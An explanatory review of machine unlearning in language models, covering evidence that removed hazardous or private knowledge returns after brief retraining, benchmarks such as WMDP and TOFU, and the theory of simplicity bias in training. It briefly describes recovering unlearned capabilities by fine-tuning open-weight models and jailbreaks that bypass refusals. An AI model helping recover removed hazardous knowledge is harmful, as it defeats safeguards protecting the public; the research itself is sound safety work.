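# Simplicity bias in neural network training and whether removed capabilities stay removed

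## The question and the background it needs

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Researchers have proposed using it to honour requests to delete personal data, deal with copyrighted text, and remove dangerous knowledge from language models, the systems behind chatbots. It often seems to work by the usual tests, but much of what was removed tends to come back if someone trains the model a little more.

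Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured this on Llama-3.1-8B, a downloadable language model from Meta. The model answered 69.8% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. After unlearning with a method called Adaptive-RMU, it scored 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. They then trained it for five passes over 50 documents of the kind the unlearning had targeted, and the score rose to 68.7%. Of the eleven methods they tested this way, three had lowered the score to chance and kept it near there. Those three had also reduced the model to guessing on general-knowledge questions, so the low scores reflect general damage to the model more than the loss of the targeted knowledge. Newer methods can slow the recovery. LOCUS, introduced in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), slows it on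 the same benchmark but does not prevent it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether retraining recovers unlearned facts or just teaches them again. They made a model unlearn facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. Retraining could not have taught the model those facts, so most of them must have still been in the model after unlearning.

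Why might training remove an ability from a model's answers but leave it in the model? One proposed explanation is that neural networks generally tend to learn simple solutions.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in those operations are its weights, and Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, but no single weight holds a fact the way a database row does. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the resulting problem that there is no clean way to find a particular training example inside a model and delete it.

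Training is a search for good weights, and it needs a measure of how bad the current ones are. That measure is the loss. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the weights together and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token at one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

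Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeated small changes to the weights. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that most reduces the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here the gradient ∇L is the list of those slopes, and the learning rate η sets the step length. In practice, each step computes the slopes on a small batch of examples, because using the whole dataset every time would take too long.

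In this plain form, the rule adjusts each weight only according to its effect on the loss. A weight that doesn't affect the loss stays where it is, even if it contributes to abilities that the current data do not exercise. Large networks have so many weights that they can fit the same data in many different ways with the same loss, so which of these training reaches depends on the procedure and the starting weights.

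Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and runs over trillions of tokens, mostly text from the web. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as examples of helpful answers. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining on a much smaller scale. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, a typical unlearning run, itself a kind of fine-tuning, used 500 batches of four texts each and took 10 to 15 minutes. The later training that tests whether the removed material returns is also fine-tuning, and is called relearning.

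Training can give a model facts, capabilities and behaviours, which the literature does not always distinguish. A fact is a single item of knowledge, such as the World Health Organization's founding in 1948. A capability is something the model can do under suitable conditions, such as answering questions about virology or finding a flaw in a program, and it usually draws on many facts and skills. A behaviour is what the model does when prompted. A model can refuse to discuss a virus while its weights still hold everything needed to discuss it, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence that a capability is gone.

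### What unlearning aims at

An unlearning task starts by dividing the training data into a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The obvious solution is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. If D is all the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure, the original model is A(D) and the ideal replacement is A(D \ S), which can contain no trace of S because it was never trained on S.

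For large models this is often prohibitively expensive. Bogen and colleagues point out that thousands of people might ask for deletion from the same model, and that even if a company handled the requests in groups it could have to retrain many times. Unlearning methods therefore start from the finished model and try to get close to A(D \ S) at a small fraction of the cost. Many of them fine-tune it on a loss with two parts:

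L = L_forget + α·L_retain.

The first part falls as the model's output on the forget set moves away from what it was. The second penalises damage to everything else, and α sets the balance between them. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the forget part is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the text in the forget set less and less probable. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that this can badly degrade the model's general usefulness. Gradient ascent and a close variant produced two of the three broken models in Ataee and Triantafillou's test.

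A loss of this kind does not require the knowledge itself to be removed. A model can score well on the forget part through erasure, where its weights no longer help produce the answers, or through suppression, where something now keeps the model from outputting them.

Even the ideal, a model that never saw the forget set, may still get some of it right, because it learned enough from similar examples. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* with a model that classifies shapes. When it is retrained without two circles and a star, it still recognises the circles, because its training data contains plenty of others, but misses the star. They would use "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular examples, such as one person's data. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples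 represent, such as the knowledge of how to make a weapon. For unlearning, the right comparison is a model that never saw any instance of the concept or behaviour. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both.

### Why anyone wants removal

Privacy was the first motive for removing data's influence from trained models. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers have often taken this to cover models trained on the data. Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still disputed, and that scrapping an entire model at one person's request would be an extreme application of the article. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. Velli (2024) explains that where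 a developer has processed personal data unlawfully, the people concerned can request erasure and an authority can order it on its own initiative, though erasing data from a trained model may be technically complex. According to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the possible orders include erasing part or all of the dataset and retraining the model.

Copyright is a second motive for removal. Ren and colleagues cite the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. But removal might not settle such disputes. According to Bogen and colleagues, even if a developer took every copyrighted picture of Spiderman out of the training data, the model might still produce something that looks like him.

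For AI safety, the concern is hazardous knowledge. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals (jailbreaks). Removing the knowledge is a much stronger safeguard, provided it is really gone, because a jailbreak then can't extract it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt how much this approach can achieve. Much of the relevant chemistry, biology and computer security has good uses as well as bad ones, and a model might reconstruct what it lost from harmless knowledge that it kept. They consider removing specific personal data a more promising application.

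If removed knowledge can return through further training, the risk depends on who can train the model. A company that keeps its weights private can restrict or refuse fine-tuning by customers. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't stop an attacker from retraining it to recover the knowledge.

### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from two tests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, which aims to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and its four-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous material, and removed anything they considered sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to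 develop. Later work uses a somewhat smaller set, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) puts at about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, which later papers call RMU. It alters the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) on hazardous input and holds them steady on ordinary text. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, it cut the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues then tried to read the correct answers off the activations with a simple classifier. It did barely better than chance, which they took as a sign that the method did more than hide the knowledge. That inference now looks premature, because in Ataee and Triantafillou's test, brief further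 training took a Llama model treated with RMU from 32.9% back to 69.4% on the biology questions. Deeb and Roger argue that such classifiers can detect information in the activations but are too weak to detect everything in the weights.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which models the privacy case. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A model first learns all of this by fine-tuning and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. The ideal result, a model that never learned about the forgotten authors, is also easy to produce by fine-tuning another copy without them. Maini and colleagues compared four unlearning methods against that copy and found none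 of them effective.

TOFU tests unlearning on facts about invented authors that a model learned in a short fine-tuning run, whereas WMDP tests knowledge the model picked up in pretraining. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning is more robust for knowledge learned in fine-tuning, so a good result on TOFU may overstate how well a method removes knowledge of virology learned in pretraining.

### The proposed explanation

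The explanation is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the training data. Once a network has an ability, a small change that suppresses it is a simpler way to lower the unlearning loss than removing it. So the ability stays in the weights, and a little further training undoes the change.

Each half has some evidence behind it. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, gave people and networks the same kind of learning task and found that both tended to pick up simple rules that did not fully fit the data. As evidence for the patch, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary web text, with no hazardous content to learn from, restored the model's biology score, in most cases within 100 steps. It concludes that unlearning teaches the model a filter and leaves the information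 in place. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares activations before and after unlearning and finds little change in the first two-thirds of the network's layers, then a sharp divergence near the output, which is roughly where one would expect a patch to be. But these two unlearning papers concern what unlearning leaves behind, and a patch could have causes other than a preference for simplicity.

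Simplicity might equally favour erasure. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) treats the ideal outcome of unlearning as the simplest solution consistent with the retain set, and a network that never had the ability could well be simpler than one that has the ability and a patch on top of it. For simplicity to favour the patched network instead, "simple" seems to have to mean something like "easy to reach from the present weights". But then simplicity may add nothing to the plainer explanation that further training tends to end close to where it began.

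Perhaps the old ability survives only because nobody trained against it for long enough, since a few hundred batches are very little compared with trillions of tokens. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned a formal grammar and was then fine-tuned to delete some of the rules. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the more steps the network needed to relearn them. Yet after the first rapid drop in the rules' use, it still relearned most levels of the grammar faster than a network starting from random weights, except for the lowest level, which took longer.

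These accounts lead to different predictions. If a preference for simplicity is the cause, changing how strongly training favours simple solutions should change how much of an ability survives, even when the starting weights, data and length of training stay the same. Testing this requires defining "simple" without assuming the answer.

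## Simplicity bias and implicit regularisation

A model is overparameterised when it has enough weights to fit its training data in many different ways. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the loss favours them. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, such as a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Simplicity bias is implicit regularisation towards simple functions, so its exact meaning depends on how simplicity is defined.

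### The smallest case

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. With more weights than training examples, infinitely many weight settings usually interpolate the data, meaning they fit every example exactly. We call the set of these settings G. Training ends at one member of G. If we find a quantity R such that training always ends at the member with the smallest R, we can describe its implicit regularisation exactly.

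For gradient descent, R is the distance from the starting weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, state the result as

w_final = the w in G that minimises ‖w − w_start‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. If training starts from zero, it therefore ends at the solution with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

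A linear model can fit a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and target 1 using any weights that satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (3, −1). The squared loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², and its gradient is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1) times (1, 2). Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2), which predicts 0.5, then to (0.15, 0.3), which predicts 0.75, and then to (0.175, 0.35). The error halves at each step, and the weights approach (0.2, 0.4). That solution has a norm of about 0.447, compared with 0.5 for (0, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0).

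This happens because every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights can move only along a line in that direction. The line meets the set of solutions at a right angle, so the meeting point is the solution closest to the starting weights. With more examples, every gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, and the same argument applies. Training doesn't change the components of the starting weights that are perpendicular to every training input, which will matter when the starting weights come from earlier training. As long as training converges, the result doesn't depend on the learning rate or the batch size.

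### The same idea for classification

A classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, predicts the sign of its output f. The usual loss for an example with label y is log(1 + e^(−yf)), the two-label version of the loss that language models use. This loss approaches zero as yf grows but never reaches it. If some setting of the weights gets every label right, scaling those weights up lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing during training and no finite weights minimise the loss. But the sign of a linear classifier's output depends only on the direction of the weights, and that direction converges.

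Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it converges to the direction of the solution of this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The solution is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary between the two labels lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. It emerges because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about that example, so nearly all of the gradient eventually comes from the examples closest to the boundary. For the single example (1, 2) with label +1, the solution is again (0.2, 0.4). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says that the maximum margin plays the same role in classification as the minimum norm does in regression.

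Unlike in regression, where the solution always depends on the starting point, the classifier converges to the same direction from any start. This may matter little in practice because convergence is extremely slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the limiting direction typically shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the distance therefore means roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

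Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to many neural networks. A network Φ with weights θ is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c:

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x).

Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added inside each layer). L is then the number of layers. The margin problem has the same form as before:

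minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Lyu and Li studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network gets every training example right. They proved that any direction the weights keep returning to is the direction of a KKT point of this problem. They did not prove that the direction eventually settles. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that it does, under a mild technical condition, in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*.

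KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions generalise the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum to problems with constraints. Here a point θ meets them if it satisfies all the constraints and there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with λᵢ = 0 wherever yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) > 1.

The weights are thus a weighted sum of one gradient per training example, and only examples exactly at the margin contribute. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) base a criterion for unlearning on these KKT conditions in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They note that a KKT point of a linear model always has the largest possible margin. A KKT point of a nonlinear network may not, so training can approach a direction whose margin is well below the maximum.

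The theorem does not cover language models, which are built on transformers. It excludes bias terms and skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer), and transformers rely on these. It also requires perfect accuracy on the training data, which pretraining on web text doesn't reach. A similar result may hold more widely, since Ji and Telgarsky saw margins converge in DenseNet, an image network with both excluded parts.

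Even where such theorems hold, which solutions count as simple depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends Lyu and Li's result to a family of optimisers that measure the size of a step differently, and each favours a large margin under its own measure. Soudry and colleagues also warn that Adam, for years the standard optimiser for deep networks, has a different implicit bias from plain gradient descent.

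### What "simple" can mean

In the regression example, two measures of simplicity rank the solutions differently. Gradient descent found (0.2, 0.4), which has the smallest norm but uses both inputs. The solution (0, 0.5) is simpler if we count active features, because it ignores the first input.

For networks, the closest equivalent to having few active features is low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang et al., 2023) studies networks whose layers are plain matrix multiplications. When the relation between inputs and targets has rank r and training starts from small weights of a particular form, learning takes place in at most 2r dimensions of each weight matrix, and the rest stays close to its small starting size. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural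 Networks* (Morwani, Batra et al., 2023) defines a network as biased towards simplicity if its output depends on only a few directions in the input, even though the other directions would be enough to train another accurate classifier.

A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, whatever its rank. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites work by Rahaman and colleagues in which networks learned low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones.

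A fourth measure is the length of the shortest description of the network's weights. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, connect it with flat minima, which are solutions where small random changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Such weights need little precision, so a short description is enough to specify them. Low-rank features are a different kind of simplicity, found in what the network computes from its inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that flatness leads to low-rank features in a class of two-layer networks when training adds random noise to the labels, but they describe the connection in general as poorly understood.

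All these measures apply to a finished network. Researchers also use "simplicity bias" to mean that a network learns simple patterns before complex ones. A network that does this could still end up with a complicated function. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes leap complexity, a formal measure of how far a target function builds up in stages, and conjectures that this measure determines how long training takes.

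### Simple patterns first

The best-known experiment on the order of learning is from 2019. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version that uses a small batch at each step. One task was to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from the last five. They wanted to know how much of the network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Writing F for the network's answers, L for the linear classifier's answers and Y for the true labels, they computed

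I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

The first term is the information the network's predictions give about the labels. The second is the information they give about the labels to someone who already knows the linear classifier's predictions.

When the network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the difference was 80% of the first term. For a random classifier as accurate as the linear one, it was only 31%, so the network had become accurate in roughly the way a linear classifier is. As training continued, the network learned patterns no linear classifier can express, but it kept the linear part even after it fitted every training example.

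Nakkiran and colleagues then replaced the linear classifier with networks of two, four and six layers and compared them with an 18-layer network. They found a similar sequence, though the phases were less distinct with four and six layers. They used the number of layers as a stand-in for complexity, but wrote that the right measure is unclear and might depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights.

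The survival of the linear part does little to explain why removed abilities persist. The linear pattern remained useful for the training data throughout, so the loss did not penalise it, whereas unlearning trains directly against the ability it is meant to remove.

### When the bias does harm

Before 2020, researchers mostly used simplicity bias to explain why large networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can also make them perform worse. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone.

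One experiment used pairs of joined images, each with a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. A standard network reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. But four kinds of network trained on the joined images all used only the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones barely changed their outputs, while randomising the digits scrambled them.

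The preference persisted even when the simple feature predicted the label less accurately. Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which one simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time and many complex features could each predict it perfectly. Networks trained on all the features reached about 95% accuracy on new data and ignored the complex ones. The same networks learned the complex features and scored 100% once the simple one was removed. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings didn't help.

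Shah and colleagues describe this as a preference for simplicity at the expense of margin. This does not contradict the maximum-margin theorem, because the two results define margin differently. Shah and colleagues mean the distance from an input to the decision boundary, whereas Lyu and Li mean the network's output relative to the size of its weights. A network can have a large margin in the second sense and a small one in the first. Morwani and colleagues combined an earlier maximum-margin result with their own analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer. They showed that, for a broad class of datasets, the maximum-margin solution in fact uses only the one feature on which a straight boundary can separate the classes.

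Simplicity bias can also grow stronger as training continues. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that when a two-layer network starts from small weights, a few groups of similar units soon dominate its output. The number of groups does not depend on the size of the network. For one type of dataset, and under an assumption they checked by experiment, the bias became stronger late in training. They suggest that networks trained to a very low loss may be harder to fine-tune for new tasks, and experiments on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues supported this.

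### Transformers

For transformers, the evidence comes from models much smaller and simpler than any chatbot. A transformer contains many attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in a sequence. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, build on an earlier study of linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse. When a linear attention model's weights start small, gradient descent trains one head at a time while the others stay near zero. This biases the order of learning and, if training stops early, also biases the model towards using few heads.

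They also trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention to continue sequences of the numbers 1 to 8 arranged in a circle. Each sequence moved by a fixed skip, so a skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. The training data included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. After training with SGD, the model predicted sequences with a skip of −2 almost as well as those with a skip of 2. One head contributed more than the other and the weights were close to low rank, which fits the idea that the model had learned one shared rule instead of a separate rule for each skip.

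### Where the bias comes from

Most of this work traces the bias to gradient descent. A rival view is that much of it is present before training, because of how networks turn weights into functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) is the standard statement of this view. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function, so the probability that randomly chosen weights give a particular function is the share of all settings that produce it. If simple functions have far larger shares, a search through the weights will tend to find a simple function first, whether or not it uses gradients.

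The underlying theory, which comes from the study of shortest descriptions, predicts what form the bias will take if such a map is biased, but does not prove that it is. The 2018 paper argues that network maps meet the theory's conditions and that many kinds of network should show the bias. *Neural Redshift: Random Networks are not Random Functions* (2024) also looks for the source of the bias in untrained networks. Evidence on low rank supports this approach. Morwani and colleagues and Yaras and colleagues both cite experiments by Huh and colleagues, who found low-rank structure in networks before and after training. According to Yaras and colleagues, the pattern held across training settings and learning methods.

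The architecture is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the theorems on margins indicate that the choice of optimiser matters. Nakkiran and colleagues also stress that an arbitrary learning algorithm would not produce the sequence they saw, even if it improved accuracy on new data. The size of the starting weights, which is part of neither the architecture nor gradient descent, matters too.

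The two explanations are compatible. An architecture could make simple functions common among all possible weight settings, and the optimiser could still determine which of those functions training reaches. One way to separate their effects is to change the optimiser while keeping the architecture and data the same.

### The Muon study

Dragutinović and colleagues did this with Muon, an optimiser that has spread quickly because it trains networks faster. DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. For each weight matrix, gradient descent computes a matrix of changes, G. The singular value decomposition of this matrix is G = USVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of independent directions and S holds the strength of the change in each. Muon drops S and uses approximately UVᵀ, so weak directions get as large a step as strong ones.

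In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the directions in the data one after another, beginning with the strongest. A direction of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. Between directions, training slows near saddle points, where the slope is almost zero although the loss could still go lower. With a simplified version of Muon, the network learns all the directions at once and at the same speed. Each direction takes time proportional to √s, so the weak ones finish first. Muon is faster because it avoids the saddle points, but the solution no longer becomes more complex gradually.

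They then tested how this affects the solution. They used a network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. All 49 pairs followed one simple rule, but training covered only 14 of them. The network trained with SGD learned the rule and gave correct answers on the other 35. The network trained with the simplified Muon fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on most of the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher rank. On the number circle, the transformer trained with Muon did poorly on the missing skip of −2.

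Losing the bias sometimes helped. In another test, every image of a digit also contained a pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did and reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel. Once the pixel was bright enough to become the dominant feature, Muon did better. This fits the results of Shah and colleagues, since a bias towards the dominant feature helps only if that feature is the one the network should use.

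These experiments are strong evidence that the optimiser affects the bias, because the architecture and data stayed the same. They do not rule out that the architecture also contributes, and they cover only the order of learning and the rank of the solution, not every kind of simplicity. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that they did not answer their questions for large models, which nobody yet knows how to train with plain SGD because training becomes unstable. But they cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, memorised more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

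## What it means for a capability to be removed

Whether a preference for simplicity lets a removed capability survive depends on what counts as removal. Suppressing a capability leaves whatever produces it in the weights. Erasure removes that too, so relearning the capability takes as much training as learning it the first time. Researchers test for removal in several ways, and a model can pass one test but fail another.

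### Low scores on a test

The easiest definition to apply is based on a test score. If a model answered virology questions before unlearning and only guesses afterwards, the capability counts as removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that most unlearning evaluations of language models use this definition, because they count any failure to give the original answer as success. They think WMDP, one such evaluation, measures the suppression of a capability.

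A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" to every question about viruses can pass a test that checks only its answers, even though it still has all its knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) analyses this case by splitting a network into a backbone, which computes internal representations of the text, and a decoder, which turns them into output. Changing only the decoder can reduce the information visible in the output to nearly zero, but it leaves the information in the representations unchanged because that depends only on the backbone.

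Unlearning can also suppress an answer too much. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) treat a model trained only on the retain set as the ideal. Suppose that model would give an answer 40% of the time, because some retained documents also support it, and an unlearning method pushes the answer below 5%. They prove that the two models' answers must differ by at least 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. Suppressing only the exact wording of the forgotten answer avoids this error but leaves the model able to paraphrase it.

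Suppression may still be enough for a developer. Ren and colleagues call it the pragmatic option because true removal often means changing every weight and is hard to guarantee. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression can be enough when the only goal is to control what users see.

### The same behaviour as a retrained model

The ideal from the first section, a model retrained without the forget set, gives a stricter definition. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so the same data can produce many different models. Yoon and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if

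distribution of Unlearn(A(D), S) = distribution of A(D \ S),

where A is the training procedure, D the full training data and S the forget set. Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between the two. One version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any single person's data. It requires, for every set M of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in M] + δ,

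and the same with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are close to zero, no test can reliably tell the models apart.

This definition settles some cases in which scores are misleading. The model should keep any answer that the retained data support and lose any general skill that came from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, then has to make the model unlearn them. Refusing to answer those problems is not enough if the model is still better at mathematics than it would have been without the solutions. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this standard, whereas Triantafillou and colleagues would call it "untraining".

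One can compare the models' weights or their behaviour, but both comparisons have problems. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can produce practically identical weights. Weights close to those of a retrained model therefore cannot prove that someone's data played no part, and the paper concludes that a definition of unlearning has to cover the procedure as well as its result. This matters a great deal for privacy but less for dangerous knowledge, where the worry is what the model can do rather than which documents it was trained on.

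A model's behaviour is a poor guide to what its weights can do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the difference between their outputs was close to zero. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model.

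Another network started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two imitators had the same architecture and target, so the faster one's head start must have come from its inherited weights. A second experiment, on removing multiplication and division, gave the same pattern.

### Facts that follow from other facts

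A model that has unlearned a fact may still retain other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fictional Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model may unlearn this but retain the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child.

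They call a fact k deeply unlearned if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

A fact is fully removed only if it can't be deduced from the facts the model still knows, using a given set of inference rules. To remove the fact of who Camila's child is, a method has to break every chain of deductions that leads to it, but it can choose which link to break in each. Tests of four unlearning methods on four language models used 100 invented people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules. When used to remove a single fact, the methods either left enough behind to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses how to trace a fact backwards to find which supporting facts to cut.

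Deep unlearning is a stricter standard than matching a retrained model. A model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child would still learn the two facts about Xavier, so by the retraining standard it should still be able to infer the deleted fact. That is the right result if the aim is to honour a request to delete one document, but a failure if the aim is to keep a secret.

### Nothing left in the weights

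Deeb and Roger define removal by the weights themselves. Imagine that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and that a developer trained a model in that world and then unlearned the date. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those in our world. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the true answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

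A model that has only learned to avoid saying "1948" fails this test, because someone could infer the answer from what it avoids. Computing the mutual information directly would take many training runs with altered facts, so Deeb and Roger estimate a lower bound with the method described in the first section, retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the others.

The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess, and Deeb and Roger restrict it to those. It is hard to apply to a skill such as finding flaws in programs, because there is no alternative answer to imagine. It also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract, so information too scrambled for anyone ever to recover would still count as present.

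### The cost of getting it back

Measuring the effort of recovery avoids both problems, and it applies to skills as well as facts. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, retrain the unlearned model on the forget set and add up the error that remains at each step:

delay = Σ (error after t steps − lowest achievable error).

A model that relearns quickly has a small total, but the total also depends on where the model starts. If the excess error begins at 8 and halves at every step, the total is 16. A model that begins at 2 and improves at the same rate has a total of 4, although it is only two steps ahead. A method can therefore raise the total by making the model worse at the forgotten task, without removing anything that helps it relearn. Deeb and Roger raise a related objection, that measures of this kind can give misleading results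 for methods designed to make fine-tuning slow.

A relearning time means little without something to compare it with. The fair comparison is a model trained on everything except the forget set. Comparing with a network with random weights sets too strict a standard for removal. A model trained on English would probably learn Korean faster than a random network even if its training data had contained no Korean, so its speed could be mistaken for a sign that it had retained some Korean.

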